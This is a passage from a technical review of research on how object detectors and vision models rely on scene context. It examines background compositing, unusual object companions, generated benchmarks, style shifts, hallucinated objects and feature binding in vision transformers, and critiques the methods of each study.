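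Zlotnikov and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar surroundings stop a candidate from forming and have little effect on confidence. The evidence that detectors miss these objects in practice is good, since nobody runs a detector at a threshold as low as 0.01. The evidence about what happens inside the network is weaker, because the confidence measure leaves out the objects whose confidence fell most. Suppose a detector gives eight objects a confidence of 0.9 and two others 0.3, and a new background lowers those two to 0.005 without affecting the eight. The existence rate falls by 20% and the measured confidence doesn't change, even though the background's only effect was to lower confidence.

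The distinction is even harder to make in DETR-family detectors, where a candidate that seems to be missing may be a slot that still has a box in the right place but now gives it a score near zero. Comparing the scores of matching slots before and after the edit, without a minimum score, would show how often this happens.

On plain backgrounds, the existence rate and confidence both fell, by 8.4% and 6.3% respectively with noise and by 2.8% and 3.0% with solid colours. Without a scene, detectors become slightly less confident about many objects, while a badly matched natural scene mostly causes them to miss some objects.

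### The peak at middle compatibility

In both the table above and the AP curves, detector performance peaks near the middle of the compatibility scale, where object and place occur together about as often as chance predicts, and falls again at the compatible end. If familiar surroundings help a detector, its performance should instead rise steadily with compatibility.

To check whether the compositing had caused this, Zlotnikov and colleagues tested the detectors on unedited COCO photographs. They used a classifier trained on Places365 to identify the kind of place in each photograph, then gave each labelled object the NPMI score of its class with that place. They divided 36,335 objects into fifths by score. All five detectors did best in the middle fifth. In the least compatible fifth, AP was 23% to 35% lower than in the middle fifth, and misses were 29% to 66% higher. In the most compatible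 fifth, AP was 6% to 14% lower and misses were 8% to 23% higher.

The team explains the results at the two ends of the compatibility range differently. In an incompatible scene, few cues support the object, so the detector misses it. In a highly compatible scene, the detector has learned a narrow range of lighting, size and arrangement, and a pasted object falls outside it. The team compares this effect to overfitting. In a scene at chance level, the detector has learned no such range, so it relies on the object alone.

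This account does not explain why AP also falls at the compatible end in unedited photographs. A pizza in a real pizzeria has the lighting, size and position expected there, so the drop must have at least one other cause.

Differences in class are an obvious possible explanation. A very common class can't score high with any place. Suppose people appear in half of all photographs and the 365 kinds of place are equally common. Even if every photograph of some place contained a person, the pair would score only 0.12. A class that appears in 1% of photographs could score 0.78 if it appeared in every photograph of a place. Only less common classes with strong ties to particular places can therefore score high, and many of these, such as forks in kitchens and books in libraries, are small and crowded together. The most compatible fifth may simply contain objects that are harder to detect.

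Size could also explain some of the loss at the other end. A car in a photograph of a kitchen is likely to be small and outside the window. Zlotnikov and colleagues don't report the classes or sizes of the objects in each fifth, so the unedited check can't separate these differences from the effect of context.

Gairola and colleagues compared the same object classes among typical and atypical neighbouring objects, and their detectors did better among typical ones. This supports the finding that detectors do worse in incompatible contexts, though for neighbouring objects rather than places. The comparison has no middle group, so it cannot test for a peak there. They also generated images with a single object and varied only the background. The Co-DINO detector scored 90.8 AP on typical backgrounds and 87.9 on atypical ones, while a version trained without the usual random changes to its training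 images showed a gap of only 0.2. Background alone seems to matter little to this detector when the image generator has fitted the object into the scene.

Composites avoid some of these problems, because the same object appears on many backgrounds and the existence rate is compared with that in the original photographs. But a new background lowers performance more for some classes than for others. In Li's experiment, classifiers' accuracy on airplanes fell by 51 percentage points in front of buildings and by 4 points in front of clouds, while no background changed their accuracy on dogs by more than about 2 points. If one fifth of the scale contains more airplanes and another more dogs, the curve will bend even if compatibility has no effect.

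The airplane result also shows that co-occurrence is a poor measure of how well an object fits its background visually. Buildings appear in 37% of COCO's airplane photographs, but a terminal behind a runway looks very different from a wall of windows that fills the frame behind the airplane. The seals on the beach may be a similar case, in which a plausible background makes the object harder to pick out.

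ContextShift's filter may add to the problem, because the most compatible backgrounds that pass it could be poor examples of the places they represent. A kitchen photograph in which a detector finds no cup, chair, sink or oven is unusual. It may be a close-up of a tiled wall, or so dark or cluttered that the detector missed everything in it. This is less of a concern for scenes such as Zen gardens, which usually contain little to filter out.

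The result also depends on the choice of scale. When Zlotnikov and colleagues ranked backgrounds by raw co-occurrence counts, AP rose steeply and then levelled off, with no fall at the compatible end. They regard the raw counts as a coarser version of the same scale, which is fair, since raw counts don't correct for how common a class is. But a fall that depends on this correction could easily come from differences between common and rare classes.

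Crude pasting is a less likely explanation, because the curves kept their shape when ContextShift repeated the single-object test with five degrees of blending, from a raw cut-out to heavy smoothing. This doesn't show how much of the overall rise in misses comes from cutting and pasting itself. Li tested the effect of pasting directly by putting each object back onto its own background, and excluded any classifier whose number of correct answers changed by more than 8 out of 800. Six of 20 classifiers failed this check on one set of photographs. ContextShift would benefit from the same control.

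The loss in detection performance on incompatible backgrounds is credible because it appears in composites where the object is unchanged. The peak is much less certain. Plotting a separate curve for each class, using objects of similar size, would greatly reduce this uncertainty, and the existing composites would be enough for a first attempt.

### Turning, shrinking and moving an object

ContextShift also keeps the background fixed and changes one object in it. It cuts the object out, fills the hole with the inpainting network LaMa, and puts the object back after rotating, resizing or moving it. The results below cover only the edited objects and are averages over the five detectors.

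| Edit | Photographs | AP, as a share of original AP | False negatives (range across detectors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 1,582 | 0.57 | +94% (+62% to +147%) |
| Shrinking | 4,952 | 0.81 | +106% (+41% to +168%) |
| Moving | 1,355 | 0.94 | +16% (0% to +41%) |
| Enlarging | 1,376 | 1.05 | −9% (−12% to −5%) |

(For moving, the summary table in ContextShift prints a fall of 16.4%, which lies outside its own range. The figures for the individual detectors average to a rise of 16.4%, so the minus sign is an error.)

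Rotating and shrinking objects gives the weakest evidence of dependence on context, because both also change the object. For rotated objects, AP fell sharply at 45 and 90 degrees and partly recovered at 180, where vertical lines stay vertical and horizontal lines stay horizontal. This pattern fits a problem with the object's appearance better than a mismatch with the scene, because an upside-down dog is surely no more normal in a scene than one lying on its side.

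Shrinking an object removes pixels and also makes its size unusual for the scene. Enlarging helps to separate these two effects, because an object that is too large for its surroundings is also out of context but has more pixels. Enlarging reduced misses in every detector, so the number of pixels evidently matters more than whether the size suits the scene, at least for objects that the team could enlarge without covering anything else. A direct control would be to shrink the whole photograph by the same amount, which removes as many pixels from the object but keeps its relative size.

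Moving an object is the cleanest of the four edits because its pixels, size and orientation stay the same, and only its position and immediate surroundings change. Objects moved by up to 40% of the image's width or height, so some must have ended up in the air or on a wall. Yet AP fell by only 6%, and YOLO26M missed no more objects than before. The cutting and filling may have caused some of that loss. Position within a familiar scene seems to matter much less than the scene itself.

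### Small objects lose the most

On noise backgrounds, the existence rate fell by 8.4% overall but by 22.0% for objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels. A small object provides little visual information, so its surroundings are more useful for detecting it.

Meivar and Avidan (2026), in *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free*, found a stronger version of this effect in image retrieval, where a program searches a collection for objects that resemble a given one. They tested ten pretrained image networks, none of them a detector. Each network processed a COCO photograph twice, once whole and once with everything outside the object painted grey. Both times, the program averaged the network's features over only the object's area and looked for the closest match among about 845,000 objects, excluding those from the same photograph. A match was correct if it belonged to the same class.

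When only the object was visible, the networks kept between 28% and 67% of their original accuracy. On average, they kept 20% for the smallest third of the objects, 42% for the middle third and 80% for the largest third. On a grey background, the networks matched a toaster to a remote control and a bench to an airplane.

The grey background caused some of these errors. The features of a failed query had moved towards those of objects photographed against plain backgrounds, and for one network a third of the changed matches were kites, which usually have only sky behind them. But pasting objects into random real scenes from another dataset also lowered accuracy in all ten networks, and in eight of them it lowered accuracy at least as much as grey did. Meivar and Avidan add that their score can't distinguish useful evidence from misleading evidence, because the grey also removes some real information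 about the object.

Retrieval is a stricter test than detection because the edited object has to match objects in ordinary photographs, so these losses don't apply directly to detectors, though the pattern by object size probably does. ContextShift's main test left out food and small accessories and used photographs with a single labelled object, which is often large. An unfamiliar background could therefore affect detection of a distant pedestrian or a cup at the back of a shelf considerably more than that test suggests.

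## Familiar objects in unusual company

Ordinary photographs sometimes show an object in unusual company, such as a skateboard beside a refrigerator. These photographs contain no editing artefacts, but they may differ from other photographs in many ways besides the unusual combination of objects. Gairola and colleagues therefore tested models on both real photographs and generated scenes, where they could control more of the picture.

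### Sorting photographs by company

The team arranged the NPMI scores for COCO's 80 classes in a matrix with one row per class. The toaster row, for example, ranks the other classes by how typical they are as companions for a toaster. For each class under study, which the team calls the anchor, the top fifth of the row are typical partners and the bottom fifth are atypical ones. A single cutoff for all rows would treat classes unequally, because people appear with almost everything and toasters with almost nothing. A typical partner must also share at least five training photographs with the anchor, while an atypical partner must share at least one training photograph and one validation photograph.

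A validation photograph goes in the toaster's typical group if it contains a toaster, at least one typical partner and no atypical partner. For the atypical group, the toaster must appear with at least one atypical partner and no typical one. A photograph of a toaster with both a microwave and a car therefore belongs to neither group. Classes from the middle of the row may appear in photographs from either group.

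These rules yielded 3,501 typical photographs but only 389 atypical ones. The team cut the typical group to 465 so that each anchor had roughly equal numbers of typical and atypical photographs. Sixteen of the 80 anchors have no atypical photographs, and another 28 have only one or two.

### The gap in each model family

The table gives the typicality gap in percentage points. ResNet-50, Swin and ViT are backbones, the networks that compute image features. Swin-L is much larger than ResNet-50.

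| Model | What it does | Score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-DINO, ResNet-50 | detects a fixed list of classes | AP | 9.5 |
| Co-DINO, Swin-L | same | AP | 5.4 |
| Co-DINO, Swin-L, trained three times as long | same | AP | 5.6 |
| Co-DINO, Swin-L, first trained on Objects365 | same | AP | 5.7 |
| Grounding DINO, Swin-B | detects classes named in a prompt | AP | 6.3 |
| DINOv3, ViT-B | classifies, using a simple layer on fixed features | F1 | 8.6 |
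| CLIP, ViT-B | matches the picture to class names | mAP | 9.5 |
| OpenCLIP, ViT-B | same | mAP | 11.0 |

A fifth family, represented by the multimodal language model LLaVA-OneVision, also falls within this range. The scores measure different things, so OpenCLIP's 11.0 doesn't mean it depends on companions twice as much as the best Co-DINO. Gairola and colleagues compare models only within a family. The detectors' AP also appears to cover every annotated object in the photographs, so their gap may include errors on the companions as well as the anchors.

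The team repeated the test with wider and narrower groups to check that the gap didn't depend on the choice of fifths. They used a ResNet-50 Co-DINO they had trained themselves, which scored 53.2 AP in typical company and 44.0 in atypical.

| Share of the row in each group | Difference in average NPMI | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.24 | 9.2 |
| 40% | 0.29 | 5.1 |
| 30% | 0.36 | 3.9 |
| 20% (main test) | 0.44 | 9.2 |
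| 10% | 0.55 | 4.9 |

The gap is positive in every row, but it doesn't grow as the contrast between the groups gets sharper. If unusual company were the main cause, the narrowest groups should show the largest gap, but theirs is about half that of the main test. Each cut uses different photographs and a slightly different set of anchors, so chance probably explains much of the variation. The average of the five gaps, 6.5, is a safer estimate for this detector than 9.2.

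A larger sample also gave smaller gaps, so although the gap is real, its size on COCO is uncertain. The team applied the same rules to Objects365, a detection dataset that supplied about ten times as many photographs. The same Co-DINO had a gap of 2.4 points there, or 4.6 when the team recalculated the NPMI scores from Objects365. Grounding DINO's gaps were 2.7 and 3.5 points, respectively. Co-DINO's AP on typical photographs was only about 35 on this dataset, so a gap of 4.6 is about 13% of the score, compared with 17% on COCO.

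### Size, occlusion and clutter

The two groups of real photographs have about the same number of pictures per anchor, which rules out one possible explanation that rarer or harder anchors fill the atypical group. However, Gairola and colleagues do not report matching the groups on object size, occlusion or clutter.

All three could easily differ. A skateboard photographed with a person, its typical partner, is often the subject of the picture, while a skateboard beside a refrigerator may be small and half hidden in a corner. Occlusion could also be greater with the person, since a rider's feet cover part of the board. Excluding photographs that contain both typical and unusual partners removes many crowded ones, because each extra class makes such a mix more likely, but it doesn't make the remaining photographs equally crowded. The partner objects differ too, and if AP covers them, a group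 with more hair driers and fewer people will score lower for that reason alone.

Comparing only anchors of similar size and visibility would address most of this, but with 389 atypical photographs, few comparisons would remain. The Objects365 photographs would suit this approach better.

### STRANGE-Bench

Generated scenes allow more control and can show pairs of objects that no photograph contains. In COCO's training set, 491 of the 3,160 possible pairs of classes never appear together. Chance doesn't explain most of these absences, because 85% of these pairs would have appeared together at least 10 times if classes occurred independently.

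STRANGE-Bench contains 5,523 scenes in 17 sub-tiers. Two show an anchor alone, on a natural or an unusual background. Ten add one to five companions, either all typical or all atypical. Another two repeat the one-companion scenes with a small anchor, and the last three show anchors with companions that never appear with them in COCO.

A small language model plans each scene's layout for the chosen classes and writes a caption, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large draws the scene. The segmentation model SAM3 then searches for each requested object and supplies its box. If SAM3 doesn't find them all, the program redraws the scene, up to a total of three drawings. Grounding DINO filters out pictures with extra or duplicate objects, and SAM3 and another detector, OWLv2, check again for extra objects. Only 44.6% of the rendered scenes enter the benchmark.

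This process controls some factors that are uncontrolled in the real photographs. Typical and atypical scenes with the same number of companions have the same number of requested objects. Their median object sizes differ by less than 0.7% of the image area, and the objects' average positions are nearly identical. The captions also specify that every object should be fully visible.

| Companions | Co-DINO, typical / atypical | Gap | Grounding DINO, typical / atypical | Gap |
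|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.8 / 87.9 | 2.9 | 94.9 / 95.0 | −0.1 |
| 1 | 90.5 / 87.0 | 3.5 | 95.0 / 94.4 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 87.3 / 79.0 | 8.3 | 93.3 / 89.7 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 86.9 / 78.4 | 8.5 | 92.4 / 88.2 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 85.5 / 77.3 | 8.2 | 90.9 / 87.2 | 3.7 |

The Co-DINO here is the ResNet-50 version. Both detectors do somewhat worse as the number of objects in typical scenes increases, so object count matters on its own. Atypical companions cause a further loss, most of which appears with the second companion and then stays about the same up to four. With five, Co-DINO's gap between typical and atypical scenes rises again, to 10.8. It isn't obvious why the second atypical companion matters so much more than the first.

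Pairs that never appear together in COCO were no harder for the detectors than other atypical pairs, at least in small groups. Most of the main never-together scenes have two companions and the rest have one. Co-DINO scored 83.3 on them, while its scores on ordinary atypical scenes with the same mix of one and two companions would average about 80. Grounding DINO scored 92.4, against about 90. The comparison is imperfect because more than half of the anchor-partner pairs in those atypical scenes also never appear together in COCO, and 40 of the 466 never-together scenes contain no such pair. Co-DINO did worse in scenes with four never-together companions, scoring 69.9 against 77.3 on atypical scenes with four companions, but only 28 anchor classes allow such a never-together scene.

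Small anchors didn't show a larger gap either. With one companion, Co-DINO's gap was 2.2 for small anchors and 3.5 for the usual mix. The apparent conflict with ContextShift, which found that small objects lose the most when the background changes, may come from different definitions of "small". Here it means up to 4% of the picture, or about 205 by 205 pixels, while the most affected objects in ContextShift were under 32 by 32.

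A classifier had far more trouble than either detector. A fine-tuned DINOv3 fell from 92.0 F1 on anchors alone against an unusual background to 48.0 with four atypical companions, but only from 91.3 to 88.6 on typical scenes. Much of the difference is probably because the classifier has to name every object from one summary of the whole picture, whereas a detector scores each location separately.

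The team also tested whether models rely on the usual arrangement of two objects, such as a rider above a horse. The generated layouts did not follow these arrangements, so models that relied on them should have recognised anchors less often in pairs with one dominant arrangement. A DINOv3 classifier showed no measurable effect.

### The drawings and the filter

To check whether the image generator had drawn strange combinations badly, the team showed people 200 scenes, half with an anchor alone and half with the anchor and never-together companions, and asked them to list what they saw. People named the anchor in 98.3% of the scenes where it was alone and 97.3% of those with companions. The DINOv3 classifier's recall on the same pictures fell from 98.0% to 67.0%. In a second study, raters judged the quality of 330 scenes without knowing which group each came from. The rate at which they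 could identify the anchor differed by at most 1.1 points between typical and atypical scenes with the same number of companions.

Given these studies, poor drawing is unlikely to explain a loss of 31 points. The studies are less decisive for the detectors, whose gaps are only a few points, because people recognise even a slightly misshapen toaster almost every time. Their scores would stay near 100% even if one group of drawings were a little worse. The studies also used an earlier, less heavily filtered version of the benchmark.

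Images from a second generator gave a rough idea of how much the gap depends on the images used. On scenes with three companions that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium generated from the same captions, Co-DINO's gap was 10.6, compared with 7.6 on the original images. Grounding DINO's gap fell from 3.6 to 1.8. With only 67 scenes in each group, the exact sizes mean little, but both gaps stayed positive.

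As in COinCO, the filter may hide part of the effect. SAM3 found 89.5% of the requested objects at the first attempt and 95.9% within three, and the program dropped any scene in which SAM3 still hadn't found every requested object. If unusual combinations of objects caused some of these misses, the measured gap is too small.

Grounding DINO's results warrant more caution because its detections helped determine which scenes the audit kept. If it mistakes a kite for a bird, for example, the audit counts the bird as an extra object and discards the scene, so the error never lowers Grounding DINO's score. The audit kept about three quarters of the renders with one companion object but fewer than half of those with five. Grounding DINO's small gaps on STRANGE-Bench are therefore weak evidence that it depends less on companion objects than Co-DINO does.

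### Larger models and more training data

On STRANGE-Bench, larger models had smaller gaps when the training data stayed the same, but the gaps did not disappear. The average gap fell from 28.1 points for a small version of DINOv3 to 19.8 for a very large one. For OpenCLIP it fell from 16.5 to 11.0, with almost no improvement from the last increase in size.

Models trained on more data didn't have smaller gaps. CLIP was trained on 400 million image-text pairs and OpenCLIP on about 2 billion. With networks of the same size, their gaps were 10.8 and 14.7. Three generations of DINO, each trained on many more images than the last, had gaps of 19.3, 21.5 and 23.9. The generations also differ in training method, and the two CLIP models in where their images came from, so these figures don't show that extra data widens the gap. But the gap remained even with a much larger collection of ordinary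 photographs, which makes sense if the same objects tend to appear together in the larger collection as in the smaller one.

All of these models are classifiers. The only evidence for detectors is in the Co-DINO rows of the first table, where changing from ResNet-50 to Swin-L cut the gap from 9.5 to 5.4, and neither longer training nor Objects365 reduced it further. Swin-L differs from ResNet-50 in design as well as size, so the improvement may not be due to size alone.

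### A steady rise or a peak in the middle

Gairola and colleagues found that models do better when objects appear alongside the things they usually appear with, whereas Zlotnikov and colleagues found that performance peaks at intermediate compatibility. These results conflict less than they seem to.

Gairola and colleagues compare only the two ends of the compatibility range. On unedited photographs, Zlotnikov and colleagues' detectors lost roughly 30% of their AP at the incompatible end and 10% at the compatible end. A detector that scores 50 in the middle would then score 35 at the incompatible end and 45 at the compatible end. Someone who measured only the ends would report a 10-point advantage for compatible scenes and miss the peak in the middle.

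The two teams also measure different kinds of context. In ContextShift, a toaster's context is the kind of place it is in, such as a kitchen, while in the typicality test it is the other labelled objects. A photograph of a toaster and a cat in a kitchen could be compatible by the first measure and atypical by the second. A familiar object nearby may also help a detector locate its target in a way that a familiar place doesn't. A person standing on a skateboard shows almost exactly where the board is, while a street only suggests that there may be one.

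The peak may also come from the unequal mix of classes in ContextShift's fifths. Gairola and colleagues prevented most of this imbalance by ranking partners separately for each anchor and balancing the photographs. If the imbalance alone caused the peak, the peak should disappear under their method.

Their published scores give only weak evidence about whether performance falls at the typical end. The ResNet-50 Co-DINO showed no sign of a fall, scoring 53.2 AP on the typical group and 51.8 on the whole validation set, which includes many photographs from neither group. The fine-tuned DINOv3 classifier, though, scored only 79.8 on the typical group, compared with 81.9 on the whole set. Neither comparison is conclusive, because the whole set also contains photographs of single objects, which are often easier. A third group, with partners only from the middle of each row, would test for the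 peak directly.

### COCO-O and changes of style

In *COCO-O*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested detectors on a much wider range of unusual pictures. They searched the internet for combinations such as "cartoon + dog + car" and had 6,782 images labelled with COCO's classes. The images fall into six domains. The table shows the mAP of a standard Faster R-CNN, which scores 37.4 on COCO itself.

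| Domain | Images | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Weather (rain, snow, fog) | 961 | 25.1 |
| Painting | 954 | 23.3 |
| Handmade objects (origami, toys, sculptures) | 961 | 16.3 |
| Cartoon | 1,996 | 13.9 |
| Tattoo | 918 | 10.1 |
| Sketch | 992 | 9.8 |

The average is 16.4, a loss of about 56%. Newer detectors also perform poorly on the hardest domains. In *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026), RT-DETR, a fast variant of DETR, lost 69% of its mAP on tattoos.

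Detectors with higher scores on COCO tend to score higher on COCO-O too, so Mao and colleagues use a measure called effective robustness to separate general progress from robustness:

effective robustness = mAP on COCO-O − 0.45 × mAP on COCO

The factor 0.45 is an estimate from 11 classic detectors. Multiplying Faster R-CNN's COCO score of 37.4 by this factor gives a predicted COCO-O score of 16.8. Its actual score is 16.4, so its effective robustness is about −0.4. DETR scores higher on COCO, at 42.0, but its COCO-O score of 17.1 is 1.8 below the prediction. Replacing Faster R-CNN's backbone with a newer one raised its effective robustness to more than 4. Changing the parts that combine features or draw boxes had much less effect.

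COCO-O changes how objects look as well as their surroundings, so DETR's result can't show that a detector in which every position draws on every other relies too much on the scene. A cartoon dog differs from a photographed one in colour, texture and outline, and would be harder to recognise on any background. Fog hides objects, and a tattoo bends with the body under it. Mao and colleagues suspect that DETR's learned object queries, or its way of matching them to true objects, fit the training data too closely, but they consider the question open.

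A model can also do well on COCO-O and badly when objects appear with unusual companions. In *DINOv3* (2025), a detector built on fixed DINOv3 features set a record on COCO-O by a clear margin. Yet a simple classifier on fixed DINOv3 features had a gap of 37.2 points on STRANGE-Bench scenes with four companions. These results don't contradict each other, because a detector and a classifier use the features differently, but a good result on COCO-O gives little reason to expect one on STRANGE-Bench. Mao and colleagues add that models trained on huge collections may have done well on COCO-O because they had already seen cartoons and sketches.

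### Missing the unexpected and reporting the expected

Context can cause a model to miss an object that doesn't belong in a scene, or to report an absent object that is typical of the scene. *ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) tested for both errors with yes-or-no questions about COCO photographs. In one example, GPT-5 missed a train in an office, and in another it reported a sports ball on a baseball field that had none.

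To find unexpected objects, the team gave GPT-5 the names of the classes that covered the most area in a photograph, used it to classify each of the photograph's other classes as likely or unlikely to be there, and kept the unlikely ones. To find objects that were expected but absent, they used CLIP to find a similar photograph and to rank the absent classes by how well they matched it. The benchmark has 1,000 questions of each kind. A manual check of 300 questions found errors in 2%.

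The most dramatic result came from a small pilot. Li and colleagues took 50 easy questions from POPE, an existing test of whether models report absent objects, and kept the pictures but changed the object in each question. On a picture of a baseball field, for example, they asked about a vehicle instead of a bat. The F1 scores of four models fell from between 96 and 100 to about 60, where guessing would score about 50. Li and colleagues conclude that the mismatch between object and scene caused the fall, but the new objects may also be smaller or harder to see. In another pair, the question about a picture of a cow changed from an absent truck to an absent sheep, and a model that answers yes may have confused the two animals.

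The full benchmark gave less extreme results. The last two models in the table are open-vocabulary detectors, and any box they drew with a confidence of at least 0.25 counted as a yes.

| Model | Unexpected objects missed | Expected but absent objects reported |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 25% | 15% |
| GPT-5 | 29% | 11% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 18% | 31% |
| OWLv2 | 37% | 19% |
| Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro | 8% | 45% |

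Grounding DINO missed the fewest unexpected objects but reported by far the most objects that weren't there. A higher confidence threshold would reduce these false reports but make it miss more objects, so neither figure alone describes how it handles context. GPT-5 was at a particular disadvantage because the team chose the unexpected objects by asking GPT-5 what it didn't expect. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

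Object size explains only part of the difficulty. Li and colleagues compared how often models found objects that were present in their own ORIC questions and in POPE's, separately for small, medium and large objects. In every size band, the share that GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL found was 10 to 17 percentage points lower in ORIC. The typicality test on real photographs lacks this control for size. Even with the control, objects can differ in class and in how much of them is visible.

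The team then trained Qwen3-VL on 600 questions of the same type, rewarding correct answers. Its F1 score rose from 79.6 to 82.8, mostly because it correctly rejected absent objects 90% of the time, up from 85%. The share of unexpected objects it found rose only from 75% to 76%.

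## Whether detectors represent whole scenes or separate objects

Detectors score lower on unusual images, but the score alone doesn't show whether they treat objects separately, represent the whole scene, or mix in features from nearby pixels. Researchers have tried to distinguish these hypotheses by controlling what the surroundings predict, hiding either the object or everything around it, generating images that a detector scores highly, and examining the network's internal values.

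### Four garments in a square

Kayhan and van Gemert used Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, for the most tightly controlled test. Each image has four quadrants. The top-left one contains a pullover or a shirt, and the network has to name which. The other three are black or contain items from eight other classes. In the fully correlated version, a pullover always appears with a dress, a coat and a bag, each in a fixed quadrant, and a shirt always appears with trousers, a sandal and an ankle boot.

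The table shows the average accuracy, over five training runs, of three very small networks that handle an object's surroundings as detectors do. One crops the image, as R-CNN does, another crops the feature map, as Faster R-CNN does, and the third, like YOLO, doesn't crop.

| Surroundings | Image cropped | Feature map cropped | No cropping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 87.9% | 88.1% | 86.9% |
| Random items | 87.9% | 86.7% | 83.7% |
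| Usual items 75% of the time | 87.9% | 89.3% | 90.4% |
| Usual items every time | 87.9% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Usual items in training, swapped in testing | 87.9% | 1.8% | 0% |

Random guessing would be right about half the time. Scores of 1.8% and 0% mean that the networks almost always predicted the garment that normally appears in those surroundings, although the real one was in full view. If the surroundings had merely interfered with recognition, accuracy would have fallen only towards 50%, so the networks must have used the surroundings as evidence.

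The random items carried no information about the answer, yet they lowered accuracy by 1.4 points in the network that crops the feature map and by 3.2 points in the one that doesn't. This loss looks like interference, but the training set had only 2,000 images, and with more images the networks might have learned to ignore the other quadrants.

Cropping the feature map did little to reduce the influence of neighbouring items. If the network used ordinary 2 by 2 pooling, each feature covers only about 10 pixels of the image, so the crop could have included at most a narrow strip of those items, which was evidently enough to affect the result.

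The last row is an extreme case. Pullovers and shirts look alike, and the surroundings always indicated the right label during training, so the networks could classify the images without learning the harder distinction. Real photographs are closer to the row where the usual items appear 75% of the time, and in that row the surroundings added only 1.2 and 3.5 points compared with black. The task also doesn't require a representation of the whole picture, since a network that learned to label any image containing a sandal as a shirt would get every fully correlated image right.

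### Hiding the object or everything else

Kayhan and van Gemert then tested YOLOv3, a Faster R-CNN and a variant of R-CNN on COCO photographs. In one series, they blacked out everything outside an object's box and then restored the surroundings in steps. In the other, they blacked out the box and restored the object from its edges inwards. They scored only the class name and were lenient about position, accepting an IoU of 0.25 for Faster R-CNN, for example.

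R-CNN performed at chance, about 1 in 80, when the object was completely hidden. Faster R-CNN did far better than chance, and YOLO did best. YOLO's accuracy was 4.7% higher with the object hidden than with the surroundings hidden.

That average combines classes with very different results. Both Faster R-CNN and YOLO lost more than 70% on dogs and fire hydrants when the object was hidden, so they needed the object itself to detect these classes. When the surroundings were hidden, YOLO lost more than 65% on baseball gloves, handbags and books, and Faster R-CNN lost 61% on bottles. YOLO detected cats, beds and giraffes better without any surroundings. Gloves and handbags usually look small in pictures, so their losses fit ContextShift's finding that changing the background harms detection of small objects most, but Kayhan and van Gemert didn't separate their results by size.

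The 4.7% probably exaggerates what YOLO can do without the object, because a black rectangle still shows the object's position, size and proportions. A black rectangle on a television stand looks like a switched-off television. YOLO recognised televisions 3.5% better when they were blacked out, and both detectors could still recognise traffic lights, which are often dark and rectangular too. A hidden book may also have other books next to it.

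Hiding an object's surroundings is also an imperfect test, because a small visible patch in a black frame is unlike any image in COCO. ContextShift's solid-colour backgrounds hurt detection much less, but most of its detectors were newer and its images kept the other labelled objects. YOLOv3 may therefore have been affected more by the loss of the other objects than by the loss of the background.

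Both detectors did best when about 100 pixels were visible on each side of the box, with Faster R-CNN reaching 90.2% and YOLO 87%. About three quarters of the classes did better with some of the surroundings than with all of them. A detector that interpreted the scene as a whole should have done better, or at least no worse, with the full photograph. The peak suggests that the useful context is mostly nearby.

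### A cat labelled as a zebra

Rosenfeld and colleagues traced one error, in which YOLOv3 labelled a partly visible cat as a zebra, to particular groups of pixels. When they blacked out everything outside the detected box, the label was still "zebra". When they also blacked out the pixels inside the box that didn't belong to the cat, the label changed to "cat". They then filled the area outside the box with random noise, and the label changed to "dog".

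The wrong label came from background inside the box, which even a detector that crops the image would have processed. The result with noise shows that pixels outside the box can matter too. Random noise contains no evidence for a dog, so it is hard to explain this change as reasoning about the scene. But this is a single picture, and noise is so unlike a photograph that the result is weak evidence of how often an ordinary background has the same effect.

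Rosenfeld and colleagues attribute the error to how detectors collect features. YOLOv3 predicts an object's class from the features in a single grid cell, and Faster R-CNN predicts it from those in a rectangle of cells. In both designs, the features of a cat's ear and those of a striped cushion behind it can end up in the same set of numbers, with no record of which belong to the cat.

They connect this to the binding problem, the question of how a visual system assigns features to the right object. Frank Rosenblatt, who invented the perceptron, an early neural network, had discussed the problem by the early 1960s. People also make binding errors. When they see several coloured letters very briefly, they may report one letter's shape with another's colour.

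Tsotsos and others have proposed a mechanism called selective tuning to explain how the brain limits interference from an object's surroundings. After a first pass through the visual system, the strongest signal travels back down and weakens the features around the chosen object. A second pass then processes the object with less interference. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect that a similar mechanism would reduce the errors they found, but they didn't build one.

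### Binding in vision transformers

Many recent models get their features from a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into small square patches and lets every patch exchange information with all the others. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested whether the features of two patches reveal if they belong to the same object. They used a probe, a small model trained to predict something from the features of a larger network that stays unchanged. Theirs computes

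P(same object) = σ(xᵀ W₁ᵀ W₂ y + b)

where x and y are the features of the two patches. The matrices W₁ and W₂ reduce each to a shorter vector, the probe multiplies the two vectors together, and σ converts the result to a probability.

With features from DINOv2-Large, a network trained without labels, the probe was right for 90.2% of pairs on photographs from ADE20K. Always answering "different" would have scored 72.6%, because most pairs come from different objects. With features from a masked autoencoder, a network trained to fill in hidden patches, the probe scored only 76.3%. The ability therefore depends on how the network was trained, not only on its design.

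In a test picture with two identical red cars, the middle layers of DINOv2 kept the cars apart, but later layers increasingly grouped all red cars together. Li and colleagues also took the part of the features that the probe relies on and shuffled it among the patches. This lowered a score for outlining individual objects from 35.1 to 28.2, so that part evidently matters for separating objects.

The 90.2% is less impressive than it looks, because two patches of the same object are usually close together. A probe can do well by linking neighbours. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, therefore measured how the probe's output for two patches of one object changes with the distance d between them, and found that it roughly follows

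P(d) = a e^(−d/λ) + c

On COCO, with features from an early layer of DINOv3, λ was about 5.5 patches and c about 0.43. The part of the probability that depends on distance therefore shrinks by 63% every 5.5 patches, leaving the constant c. The measured probability fell from 0.69 for the closest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart, so the probe gave the two ends of a large object less than an even chance of belonging together. On ADE20K, its accuracy on pairs from the same object fell from 97.5% for objects of 2 to 4 patches to 61.6% for objects of 64 or more.

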